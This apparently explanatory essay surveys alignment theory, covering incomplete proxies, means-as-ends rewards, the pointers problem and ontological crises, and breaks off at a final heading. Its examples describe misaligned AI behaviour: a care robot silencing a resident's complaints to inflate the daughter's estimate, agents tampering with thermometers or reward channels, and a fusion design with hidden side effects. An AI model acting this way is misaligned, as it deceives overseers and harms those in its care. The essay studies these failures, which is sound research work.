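*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of a proxy is bound to do harm. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the attributes can no longer all increase together. The designer gives the agent a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it covers. The agent then increases the proxy as far as it can.

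They prove that the person's utility ends up at or below any level u one cares to name, however low, if two conditions hold:

- For every u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u and on the proxy.

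The proof starts from the set of achievable states with utility of at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and spending the freed resources on an included one raises the proxy score above that maximum, so the new state must lie outside the set and have utility below u. An agent that keeps improving the proxy must therefore leave the set eventually. The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee covering every incomplete proxy. If it fails, an agent can raise some incomplete proxy to its limit without driving utility down to every such level.

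Suppose, for example, that an agent divides a budget of 12 units among three goods. True utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, but the proxy leaves out the third good. The agent splits whatever it does not spend on the third good equally between the other two.

| Omitted good | Each of the other two | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 0.1 | 5.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
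| 0.001 | 5.9995 | 3.58 | −3.32 |

Between the last two rows, the proxy gains less than 0.02 and true utility loses more than 4.5. If some rule kept the omitted good from falling below 1, true utility would fall only to 3.41, which is why the second condition matters. (The theorem assumes a utility defined for negative amounts as well, so the logarithms illustrate it without being a strict instance.)

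In this example the agent starts from the best possible division, so any change does harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system recommends content using a proxy made up of advertising revenue and quality of engagement. Optimising the proxy helps at first, but it omits diversity of content and community well-being, and the losses in these later outweigh the gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them. One is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its present value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in utility. A designer who could name all of these attributes could have included them in the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the remedy is hard to arrange when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

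The alternative is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent may waste resources, because it could destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the agent never wastes resources, the person should choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Small improvements in that proxy then increase utility too. In the budget example, once the third good has fallen to 0.1, spending on it adds utility at a rate of 10 per unit, compared with about 0.17 for the others, so the person would include the third good in the next proxy. The agent must also work slowly enough for the person to step in before the choice of attributes becomes outdated.

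Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person builds the proxy from the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the agent holds the rest fixed. This leads to the best achievable state under some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the resource constraint.

The interactive remedies require a person who can see the state of the world and knows what each attribute is currently worth. The daughter who visits on Sundays does not meet these requirements. If she cannot see that her mother is in pain, she has no reason to add pain to the next proxy. The theorem describes optimisation carried to the limit, not how soon harm begins. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew.

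### Treating a means as an end

A designer can also cause trouble by including too much in the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can ruin the outcome.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 and it may stay or move on. If it moves on, it reaches the goal, collects a large reward M and returns to the common state.

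If ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle lasts about 102 steps, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Now consider a designer who wants to encourage the agent and gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. This new reward is only a hundredth of the reward for the goal. Completing cycles now earns 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, but staying in the intermediate state forever earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve.

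Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. A state's value is the total reward that a person expects to follow from it, relative to the average. If any fixed fraction of value is mixed into the reward, however small, the agent ends up with −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the agent can reach highly rewarding states only rarely but can linger in states that are promising but unrewarding in themselves.

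The same mistake can arise even when no one writes the reward by hand. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be thinking of their health. A common method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two options. If they also consider what will follow, the method can learn value and treat it as reward. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder leading to a key that the player needs to finish the level, and stayed there.

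Shaping that follows Ng's rule avoids this problem. An agent that stays in the intermediate state gains and loses the same Φ at each step, apart from the discount, so waiting there earns it nothing extra. Without the rule, a car might exploit rewards for good driving habits as badly as the agent in the three-state example, depending on how long it could keep collecting them without finishing its journey.

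### Comparing rewards with an expert's rankings

Knox and colleagues complained that they could find no research on how to measure the degree to which a reward function fits what people want. Knox later joined a group that proposed such a measure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask an expert to compare pairs of behaviours and count how often the reward function ranks them the same way. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ those tied only in the expert's ranking. The score is

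(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The designer can calculate it before training anything and without knowing the "true" reward. Ng's form of shaping leaves the score unchanged if the behaviours in each pair start from the same situation.

The driving example gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would presumably reverse those two. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

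Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of their choices without the measure and 93% with it. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking of 12 behaviours from the task's own performance metric, not from a person's judgement.

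A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a human expert's preferences and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts when the designers had seen the score, and in 20% when they had not. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the score directly.

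The score addresses Knox's complaint, but a high value can hide a serious fault because every pair counts equally. Twelve behaviours make 66 pairs. If a reward function gets only one pair wrong, it scores (65 − 1) / 66, or 0.97, even if that pair is the parked car and the car that sometimes crashes. Looking at the pairs that disagree, as well as the total, would help the designer find such faults. The follow-up study also assumed that the eight given features were enough to express the goal, so it tested how well people choose weights but not how well they choose features. The expert can rank only what is visible. A nurse who compares two videos of the care robot's resident lying still may rank them equally, although the resident is napping in one and in pain in the other.

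### Limited agents and the evaluator's measure

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto argued in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) that the ideal reward function need not copy the evaluator's measure. An agent with limited time to learn may do better by that measure when it learns from a different reward.

The grid world in Muslimani's first study is a modified version of one of their tasks. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The evaluator counts the time steps in which the agent is not hungry. The agent becomes thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty. If it is rewarded only for not being hungry, it may take a long time to discover that drinking helps. A reward that also depends on thirst can teach it this sooner. In Marklund and colleagues' account of this work, a search for the rewards that produce the most successful agents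 often finds ones that include means as well as ends. Biologists give a similar explanation for why animals enjoy food and play, which contribute only indirectly to their genetic fitness.

This is compatible with Knox and colleagues' advice if the designer writes down the evaluator's measure separately and uses it to judge the result. The thirst term then serves only to help the agent learn, and the designer can drop it if agents start drinking all day. Without a separate measure, nobody can tell whether the extra reward has helped. For the grid world, a program can count the hungry time steps. For the care robot, the designer would need a better measure of comfort than the reward, but used a proxy because there was no such measure.

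## Objectives that refer to variables in the evaluator's own model

The care robot's designer had no better measure of comfort than the reward function. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked what inputs a better measure would take. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. The daughter cares about her mother's pain, not about the sounds from which she infers it. She also wants her mother to actually be free of pain, and merely believing it would not satisfy her. Wentworth finds these two points hard to reconcile. "Pain" is a variable in the daughter's model, but the robot acts on the world through its own model.

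### A utility function over latent variables

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner with a causal model, which lists variables and the ways they affect one another. Write Z for the latent variables the person cares about and Y for her observations. Her utility U(Z) is a number that rises as things get better by her lights. She chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[U(Z) | do(A = a)],

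which is the average utility she expects if she does a. In the simplest version of the care robot example, Z is either "pain" or "no pain", and U is 0 or 1 accordingly.

A function of observations, f(Y), can replace U(Z) only if the observations determine everything that U depends on. Here they do not, because the nap, where U is 1, and the silent pain, where U is 0, can produce the same observations. The designer could set f(Y) to the average utility given the observations, E[U(Z) | Y], but this is an estimate and can be high when the actual utility is 0.

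The other option is a function of the agent's variables, g(M). It equals U(Z) if M contains enough information to determine U(Z) and g extracts it correctly. A robot that sorts sounds only by loudness fails the first condition. A robot with a detailed model of inflamed tissue, nerve signals and muscle tension might meet it, but someone would still have to work out which combination of those quantities the daughter calls pain, because training the robot to predict its sensor readings does not identify that combination.

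Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. He chose the name because people's latent variables feel to them like pointers to real things.

### Three difficulties with latent variables

Z may match nothing in the agent's model, or nothing in the world. Wentworth thinks "tree" is fairly safe from this problem. Trees share a pattern, so an observer can learn something about one tree by examining another, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. No such pattern supports the concept of a ghost or a perpetual motion machine.

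A person may also never compute Z. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth compares a human world model to a short program that can generate an infinite list but works out only the entries somebody requests. Values can work the same way, because choosing requires only a comparison. If

U = f₁(Z₁) + f₂(Z₂) + … + fₙ(Zₙ)

and a decision affects only Z₃, the person can compare the values of f₃(Z₃) and ignore the rest. The daughter can choose between two treatments for her mother's hip without considering the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, even if she values it. So an agent that learns her values by watching her choices learns nothing about the terms that her choices never affect. This matters more if the agent can affect things that she cannot.

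Finally, the data may not determine Z. A video of a tree doesn't reveal the position of every atom, and what looks like a smile may be a grimace. Waiting doesn't always help. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, he might never find out, but he would still have wanted it to be on board.

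One commenter doubted that people care about the truth for its own sake, and suggested that we may want our friends to be happy, and not just seem happy, because we expect the pretence to break down and upset us later. The plaque example is a good reply, since nobody expects the spacecraft to return. But it will persuade only readers who share Wentworth's reaction, and someone who doesn't care about the missing plaque has not made a logical error.

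The person's model may also predict badly. An agent that uses it will make the same errors, but a model that predicts better may have no variable for what she values.

### Treating pain or silencing complaints

In Wentworth's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. If a genocide goes unreported, the pictures look fine and the person ranks the world higher. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

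The care robot can face a similar choice. Suppose the resident is in pain, and her daughter learns of it only through complaints. The robot can treat the pain, which works with probability 0.7, and the resident complains if the treatment fails. Or it can silence her, perhaps by telling her that complaints upset her daughter, and the pain continues. The daughter assigns probability 0.9 to "no pain" when she hears no complaint and 0.1 when she hears one.

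| Action | True expected utility | Daughter's estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the pain | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 |
| Silence the complaints | 0 | 0.9 |

A robot that maximises the daughter's estimate will silence her mother. The exact numbers hardly matter. Let p be the chance that treatment works, q the probability of "no pain" that the daughter assigns when she hears nothing, and r the probability she assigns after a complaint. Silencing beats treatment by

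q − [pq + (1 − p)r] = (1 − p)(q − r).

This is positive whenever treatment can fail and silence reassures the daughter more than a complaint does, so even a treatment that works 99% of the time scores lower than silencing complaints. The robot could treat the pain and also silence any complaints, but that scores 0.9 as well, so adding the treatment doesn't raise the estimate.

The daughter may judge well on ordinary days, when perhaps nine out of ten afternoons without a complaint are free of pain. Her rule fails because the robot has changed the reason for the silence. The same incentive can arise whenever designers train an agent on fallible feedback.

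Wentworth considers the obvious fix of describing the AI's possible actions and asking the person to rank those. This works here because, if the daughter knows that the robot plans to discourage complaints, she also knows that she can infer nothing from silence, and she can rate the plan 0. But she needs enough time and brainpower to trace the consequences of each action, and a model accurate enough to get them right. The action must also make sense in her model. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not make sense to a premodern thinker. The daughter might similarly be unable to tell whether changing the dose of an unfamiliar drug would relieve the pain or make her mother too drowsy to mention it.

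The table has a column for true utility only because pain is assumed to be a real state of the resident in the example. Wentworth makes the same point about his genocide story. An estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value, and the pointers problem is the question of when one exists.

### Demski on whose model to trust

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers problem", separated several related problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). One is defining what it would mean for people to evaluate their values better than their limited brains allow. Another is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and beliefs. Stuart Armstrong has argued that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out a utility function with its sign flipped. A third is that an AI uncertain about someone's values may have an incentive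 to make those values easier to satisfy. Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about ontology mismatch, where a concept in one party's model has no exact counterpart in another's.

Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that produces the symptoms, but according to Demski many psychologists see it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people want to eliminate depression but cannot hold this detailed picture in their heads, while an AI has the detailed picture but no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is gone. It also should not use the cruder human model, because it would then treat people less effectively than it could.

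Wentworth proposes translation as the answer. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of his post "Alignment as Translation" describes the main challenge as the discrepancy between the user's abstractions and the AI's. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but that there may be no good translation, in which case he wants the AI to fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. (In later work on natural latents, Wentworth tries to establish when translation is possible.) Demski also doubts that the person who wants help has much reason to ask for a translation.

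Demski suggests that the evaluator should ask whether, according to her own model, the AI's estimate of depression correlates with Z, the variable for actual depression in that model. If designers rewarded a correlation with her estimate of Z instead, the AI could succeed by fooling her. She can also believe that the AI judges Z better than she does, just as she might defer to a psychiatrist who had won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression. Demski would have the AI maximise people's values using models that people believe track what they care about.

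This seems right for the care robot. The daughter would presumably prefer the robot to rely on a good nurse's judgement of pain rather than her own, and she can want that without sharing the nurse's concepts. But the proposal depends on her being right about whom to trust. A robot that was better at sounding like a nurse than at detecting pain might win her trust. Demski notes that people can examine an AI's design as well as its behaviour, which would help the daughter if she understood the design.

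In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski goes further and argues that an AI should start from both the person's utility function and her prior, meaning her beliefs before seeing the evidence. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, she may reject its plans even if it has her values exactly right. If she does trust its methods of learning, an AI that started from her prior would trust them too, so nothing would be lost by starting there. Because human beliefs are often a mess, Demski has in mind the prior that people would endorse on reflection, though nobody has a procedure for extracting it.

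A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* tried to show how someone's values could stay the same when her beliefs change. In the reviewer's proposal, she has a coarse model with a fixed set of states and a reward r for each. Every detailed theory she might come to believe has its own states s and a map ι that assigns each of them to a coarse state. Her utility under that theory is r(ι(s)). One theory of hips might describe worn cartilage and another might describe oversensitive nerves, but each theory's map would determine which of its states count as "pain".

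According to the reviewer, an AI that shares the person's prior could still do better than she does because it can have different sensors and actions, including access to a computer that lets it consider more theories. But the scheme leaves the coarse states fixed, so it seems better suited to learning more about pain than to discovering that one of the coarse concepts refers to nothing.

### Values about ghosts

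Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts if ghosts don't exist. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. De Blanc studied a similar problem for an agent that changes its own model.

Demski admits that this seems harmless at first, because nobody has to worry about the happiness of ghosts that don't exist. One comment on Wentworth's post proposed that the AI do what would make ghosts happy if they were real. A later one pointed out that a person can want ghosts to be happy if they exist without believing that they do. Demski therefore makes the example harder in two steps. First, suppose that nearly everyone tries to please their ancestors' ghosts, and explains in those terms why honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter. Learning that there are no ghosts would then be a serious matter. Even so, if a person's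 beliefs already determine how she would respond to the news, an AI that understood her well enough could predict her response and act on it.

In the second step, she doesn't trust her own response. She would eventually settle on a new outlook, but she has no confidence now that it would be a good one. She might keep her values and drop the explanations, or drop everything she had justified by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have held anyway and which the ghost beliefs had distorted. Demski concludes that she needs philosophical help and considers this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

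One commenter thought such a person would be unusual. Most of what makes people protect their families doesn't depend on a belief in ghosts, even if they cite ghosts when asked, so the news wouldn't change most of their behaviour. This is plausible for family affection, but less so for funeral rites or the treatment of the dead, which may depend more on the belief.

Wentworth and Demski disagree about how general a solution could be. Wentworth thinks there is probably a general method for matching variables between models, as long as it is allowed to report an error in cases like ghosts. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to resolve such errors. Demski would not impose a method from outside, because people also have preferences about how to deal with a missing concept.

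### Finding a concept and rewarding it

A commenter named Richard objected that Wentworth had conflated the problem of finding the variable in an AI's model that matches what people mean with the problem of making the AI care about that variable. He argued that a very capable AI will probably understand English, so people can find the variable by describing what they mean. He called the second problem the motivation problem and illustrated it with an imagined alien who learns exactly what humans mean by happiness but remains indifferent to it.

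Wentworth replied that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people need to know which one it is, or have some other way of pointing to it, before they can build a feedback signal from it. Suppose designers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. Even if the AI has a precise model of what she wants, it can still give her a design with side effects that she won't notice until she has pressed the button.

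Richard answered that the pointer would then depend on the alien. An obedient alien would need a sentence, one that learns from rewards would need labelled examples, and a third might need neurosurgery. This sounded to him like an entire plan for aligning an AI. Wentworth thought the cases shared a core problem. The sentence must cover everything the alien would not guess, the examples must reward the right thing in every relevant respect, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. He counts all of that as part of the pointers problem, but not the problem of getting an AI to follow a specification once it has one.

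The dispute is partly about a name, but Richard's distinction is useful. In the pain calculation, the robot may have a good variable for pain, but it silences the resident anyway because its objective refers to the daughter's estimate. Understanding the word "pain" better would not change that. The ghost case has a problem at an earlier step, because no variable in an accurate model matches the concept.

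Another commenter, writing after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, thought that language models had more or less solved the problem of telling a machine what we mean. Asked to pass the butter, a robot running such a model passes the butter on the table rather than looking for some other butter. This is good evidence that machines can learn many human concepts from text. But unlike the person who asked for the butter, who can see whether it arrives, the daughter cannot see whether her mother is in pain.

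## What happens to an objective when the agent changes its model of the world

A designer may find the right variable in an agent's model and define the objective over it, but the agent may later replace the model. De Blanc calls the result an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function assigns values only to states of the old ontology, so the agent cannot compare plans until the function is translated into the new one.

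His example is an agent that learns classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its classical model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its utility depends only on its sensor readings. The set of possible sequences of readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc, who regards any reward signal as a proxy, rejects this approach because the agent may manipulate whatever delivers the reward. For example, a heating system that maximised a thermometer's reading could do just as well by warming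 the thermometer instead of the room.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc writes his models of hidden states and sensor readings as matrices. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ has one column per present state, listing the probability of each next state. A matrix A has one column per state, listing the probability of each reading. The agent's possible actions and readings are the same in both models.

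De Blanc starts with a utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀, and looks for a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of O₀. The new utility function is then U∘φ, which translates a new state into old terms and applies U. Because φ is stochastic, it may map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, and the new state's utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. If φ maps a new state to "warm" with probability 0.7 and "cold" with probability 0.3, and their utilities are 1 and 0, the new state has utility 0.7.

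He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly copies of each other, φ should nearly match them state for state. To achieve this, he adds a reverse map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and chooses both maps so that each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action x in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the old transition matrix T₀ˣ and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also predict similar readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

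De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is zero if q equals p, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. If p is certain of one outcome and q gives that outcome a probability of 1/4, the divergence is ln 4, or about 1.39. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The two maps should minimise

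Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two terms for readings, which makes those matrices the wrong size. His text describes the terms correctly.)

### From four squares to five

De Blanc tests the method on his corridor of four squares, here labelled a to d. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It wants to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). The old matrix for stepping right is:

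| To | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A₀ gives each end its own reading and the two middle squares the same one.

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares, 1 to 5. The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more middle square. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, settling on several different solutions. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

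| Old square | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reverse map was:

| New square | Old a | Old b | Old c | Old d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

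The readings match the ends of one corridor to the ends of the other, so the three new middle squares have to share the two old ones. No pair of maps can make the simulation perfect, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. For example, an agent that steps right from square 2 arrives at square 3. In the old model, square 2 translates to b and the predicted next state is c, which translates back to square 3 with a probability of 0.283. This column adds ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26, to the total divergence.

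The new utility function is Uφ, which is the bottom row of φ, or (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer, though he allows that someone might prefer the square next to the end because the corridor turned out to be longer. If the old goal had been square c, the new utilities would have been (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), which also seems reasonable.

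De Blanc says that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the old squares, since b and c each return to themselves about 85% of the time, but not of the middle square of the new corridor, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. This loss does no harm when the goal is at one end of the corridor.

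### Goals that the structure cannot settle

Because the method ignores the names of states, it can fail when two old states behave alike but differ in value. Suppose the care robot's old model has a state for "napping" and one for "in pain", and swapping them leaves every matrix unchanged. The designer gives them utilities of 1 and 0. The robot then adopts a medical model that distinguishes an inflamed hip from a healthy one. For any φ that translates "inflamed" as "in pain", another translates it as "napping" and has the same total divergence. If the program settles on the second translation, the robot will try to keep the hip inflamed.

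The old model distinguished pain from a nap only by name. The designer's utility function depended on those names, so translating it to the new model requires some other source of information about them. The evidence that led to the new model may help. For instance, special relativity came with a rule for adding velocities that agrees with the old rule at low speeds, so physicists did not have to search for the connection afterwards.

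A finer model can also reveal a choice that the old goal left open. Suppose an agent knows ten positions along a line, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position is its number. It then learns to distinguish a hundred positions. If φ maps each block of ten new positions to one old position, the agent gets a utility of 9 anywhere in the last block and has no reason to go to the end. A stochastic map could smooth the steps in utility, but the old utility function doesn't determine whether the designer wanted the agent in the last tenth of the line or as far along as possible.

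In an early forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. Another thought it was premature to look for an algorithm when so many philosophical questions remained open. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. He published it mainly to get other people working on the problem.

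### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, studied the problem with a goal that seems much easier to define than comfort. In *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, he imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Ontology identification is the problem of making such a goal keep referring to the same things in the world when the agent's model of the world changes.

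Physicists may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of. Even if they are right, the programmer may be unable to find carbon atoms in the agent's model. A related tutorial, *ontology identification*, describes the first problem as an unknown territory and the second as an unknown map.

Yudkowsky starts with AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that predict sensor readings and rewards from the agent's actions. Such a program may predict a webcam's pictures perfectly, but the programmer has no general rule for where to look for diamonds in its workings. The program might even make its predictions by simulating a civilisation that works them out. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, since the agent could build a device that shows such pictures to the webcam.

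The programmer might instead allow only hypotheses that people can read. Suppose the programmer knows the physics of about 1900 and requires every hypothesis to be a simulated universe of indivisible atoms, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom. The utility function counts the 6s that have exactly four other 6s attached. Yudkowsky calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

The agent then observes nuclear and quantum effects. It cannot adopt nuclear physics, because all its hypotheses describe a world made of indivisible atoms. The simplest remaining explanation is probably that an enormous computer, built of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe it imagines outside the computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in our universe.

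Allowing nuclear hypotheses as well makes no difference if the utility function returns 0 for them because they contain no 6s. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of nuclear physics. Turning a mountain into diamond then has zero utility under the nuclear hypotheses. If some other action would add one unit of diamond under the remaining hypotheses, its expected utility is 0.001. The agent prefers that action unless converting the mountain would also produce diamond in the imagined outside universe.

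A programmer today could avoid this failure by defining carbon by its six protons. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century and may find something more basic. Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear well before such a discovery. A realistic agent would use a model of the world with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time, without any new physics.

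### Finding the diamonds again

Yudkowsky discusses several ways to reattach the goal after such a change but doesn't work out any of them in detail. One is that the agent's hypotheses could use a language that makes causes and categories explicit but can still describe any environment. If the best explanation of the data contained a category for diamond, the programmer would know where to look for it. However, the simplest hypothesis in that language might be a simulation of some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it.

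If such a language worked, the utility function could contain a description of carbon's structure. The agent would search its model for whatever fitted the description, and search again whenever the model changed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar proposal, in which the agent fails or keeps exploring its environment if nothing in its learned model matches. To write a usable description, the programmer still has to guess how the agent will represent carbon.

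Another option is to show the agent pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused them. This requires a way to pick out the right cause, since a picture also depends on the camera and the photographer. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that an agent that can reason about distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them is probably simulating it. That superintelligence could then choose what the agent considers the most probable cause of the pictures.

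When several things in the new model match the agent's original goal, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But the goal then has to refer to the programmers, and a change of model can affect that reference too. An agent that identifies programmers as objects made of carbon atoms may be unable to find them if its new model has no carbon atoms.

One commenter on the Arbital article thought the problem arose only because the diamond example tempts people to write a concept by hand into a fixed model of the world. An agent that has learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same method to recognise programmers under a new theory. Its belief about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics.

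This is a strong objection to hand-written definitions, and people do seem to work this way. Chemists could still identify diamonds after they learned about protons. But the objection doesn't show that an agent's objective will change along with its concepts. An agent could understand that diamonds contain protons while its utility function still counted 6s. The commenter also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a problem, and objected mainly to this way of describing it.

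### Rescuing the utility function

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky discusses how people should respond when their own model of the world changes. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y inherits the value of X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and physicists then showed that heat consists of the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, people who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should go on doing so. Someone might object that there is really no heat and so nothing to value. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses a fact with a recommendation. It is a fact that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but the claim that only basic ingredients can have value is a recommendation, and he sees no reason to follow it.

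He doesn't claim that logic forces anyone to accept the rule. An agent that has lost all interest in warmth is consistent, and so is one that values moving particles. He addresses the argument to people who are still confused and have to decide which of the two agents to become.

The rule is easy to apply when a single Y matches X. If people had treated the heat of a chilli and the heat of a fire as the same thing, they would have to decide whether both deserved the value they had given to warmth. In other cases, Yudkowsky advises going back a step. Suppose someone came to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric and that the fluid was what made warmth good. On learning that heat is the motion of particles, they can attach to that motion the feelings they had about warmth before they heard of caloric. They needn't look for the thing most like caloric, which might be electricity.

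This suggests that Demski's people, who explain honesty by their ancestors' ghosts, could go back to what they felt about honesty before anyone mentioned ghosts. But it is unclear how far back to go. Yudkowsky points out that Christian theology helped produce explicit opposition to slavery, though he considers some of the beliefs involved factually mistaken. Discarding every moral view with such a history could therefore lose some of the best, while keeping them all could preserve a good deal of cruelty and incoherence. He leaves open which explicit theories to rescue. This advice gives a programmer a sensible default, but no procedure for finding Y in an agent's model.

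### Concepts without a single counterpart

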